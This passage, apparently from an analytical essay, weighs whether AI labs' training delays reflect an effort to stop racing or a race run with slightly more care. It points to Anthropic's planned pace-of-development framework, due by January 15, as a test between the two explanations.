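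The labs' statements fit an attempt to stop racing and pace development, but the size of their delays fits a race in which everyone is taking slightly more care. In January, Anthropic has to decide whether to begin its training run, and it plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by the 15th, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). What happens then should help show which explanation is right. If Anthropic extended the delay after a rival had pulled ahead, or if OpenAI or Google postponed a run of its own in response, fear of falling behind would look much weaker than the argument assumes. If Anthropic started early because a rival had moved, that fear would look about as strong as the argument says.
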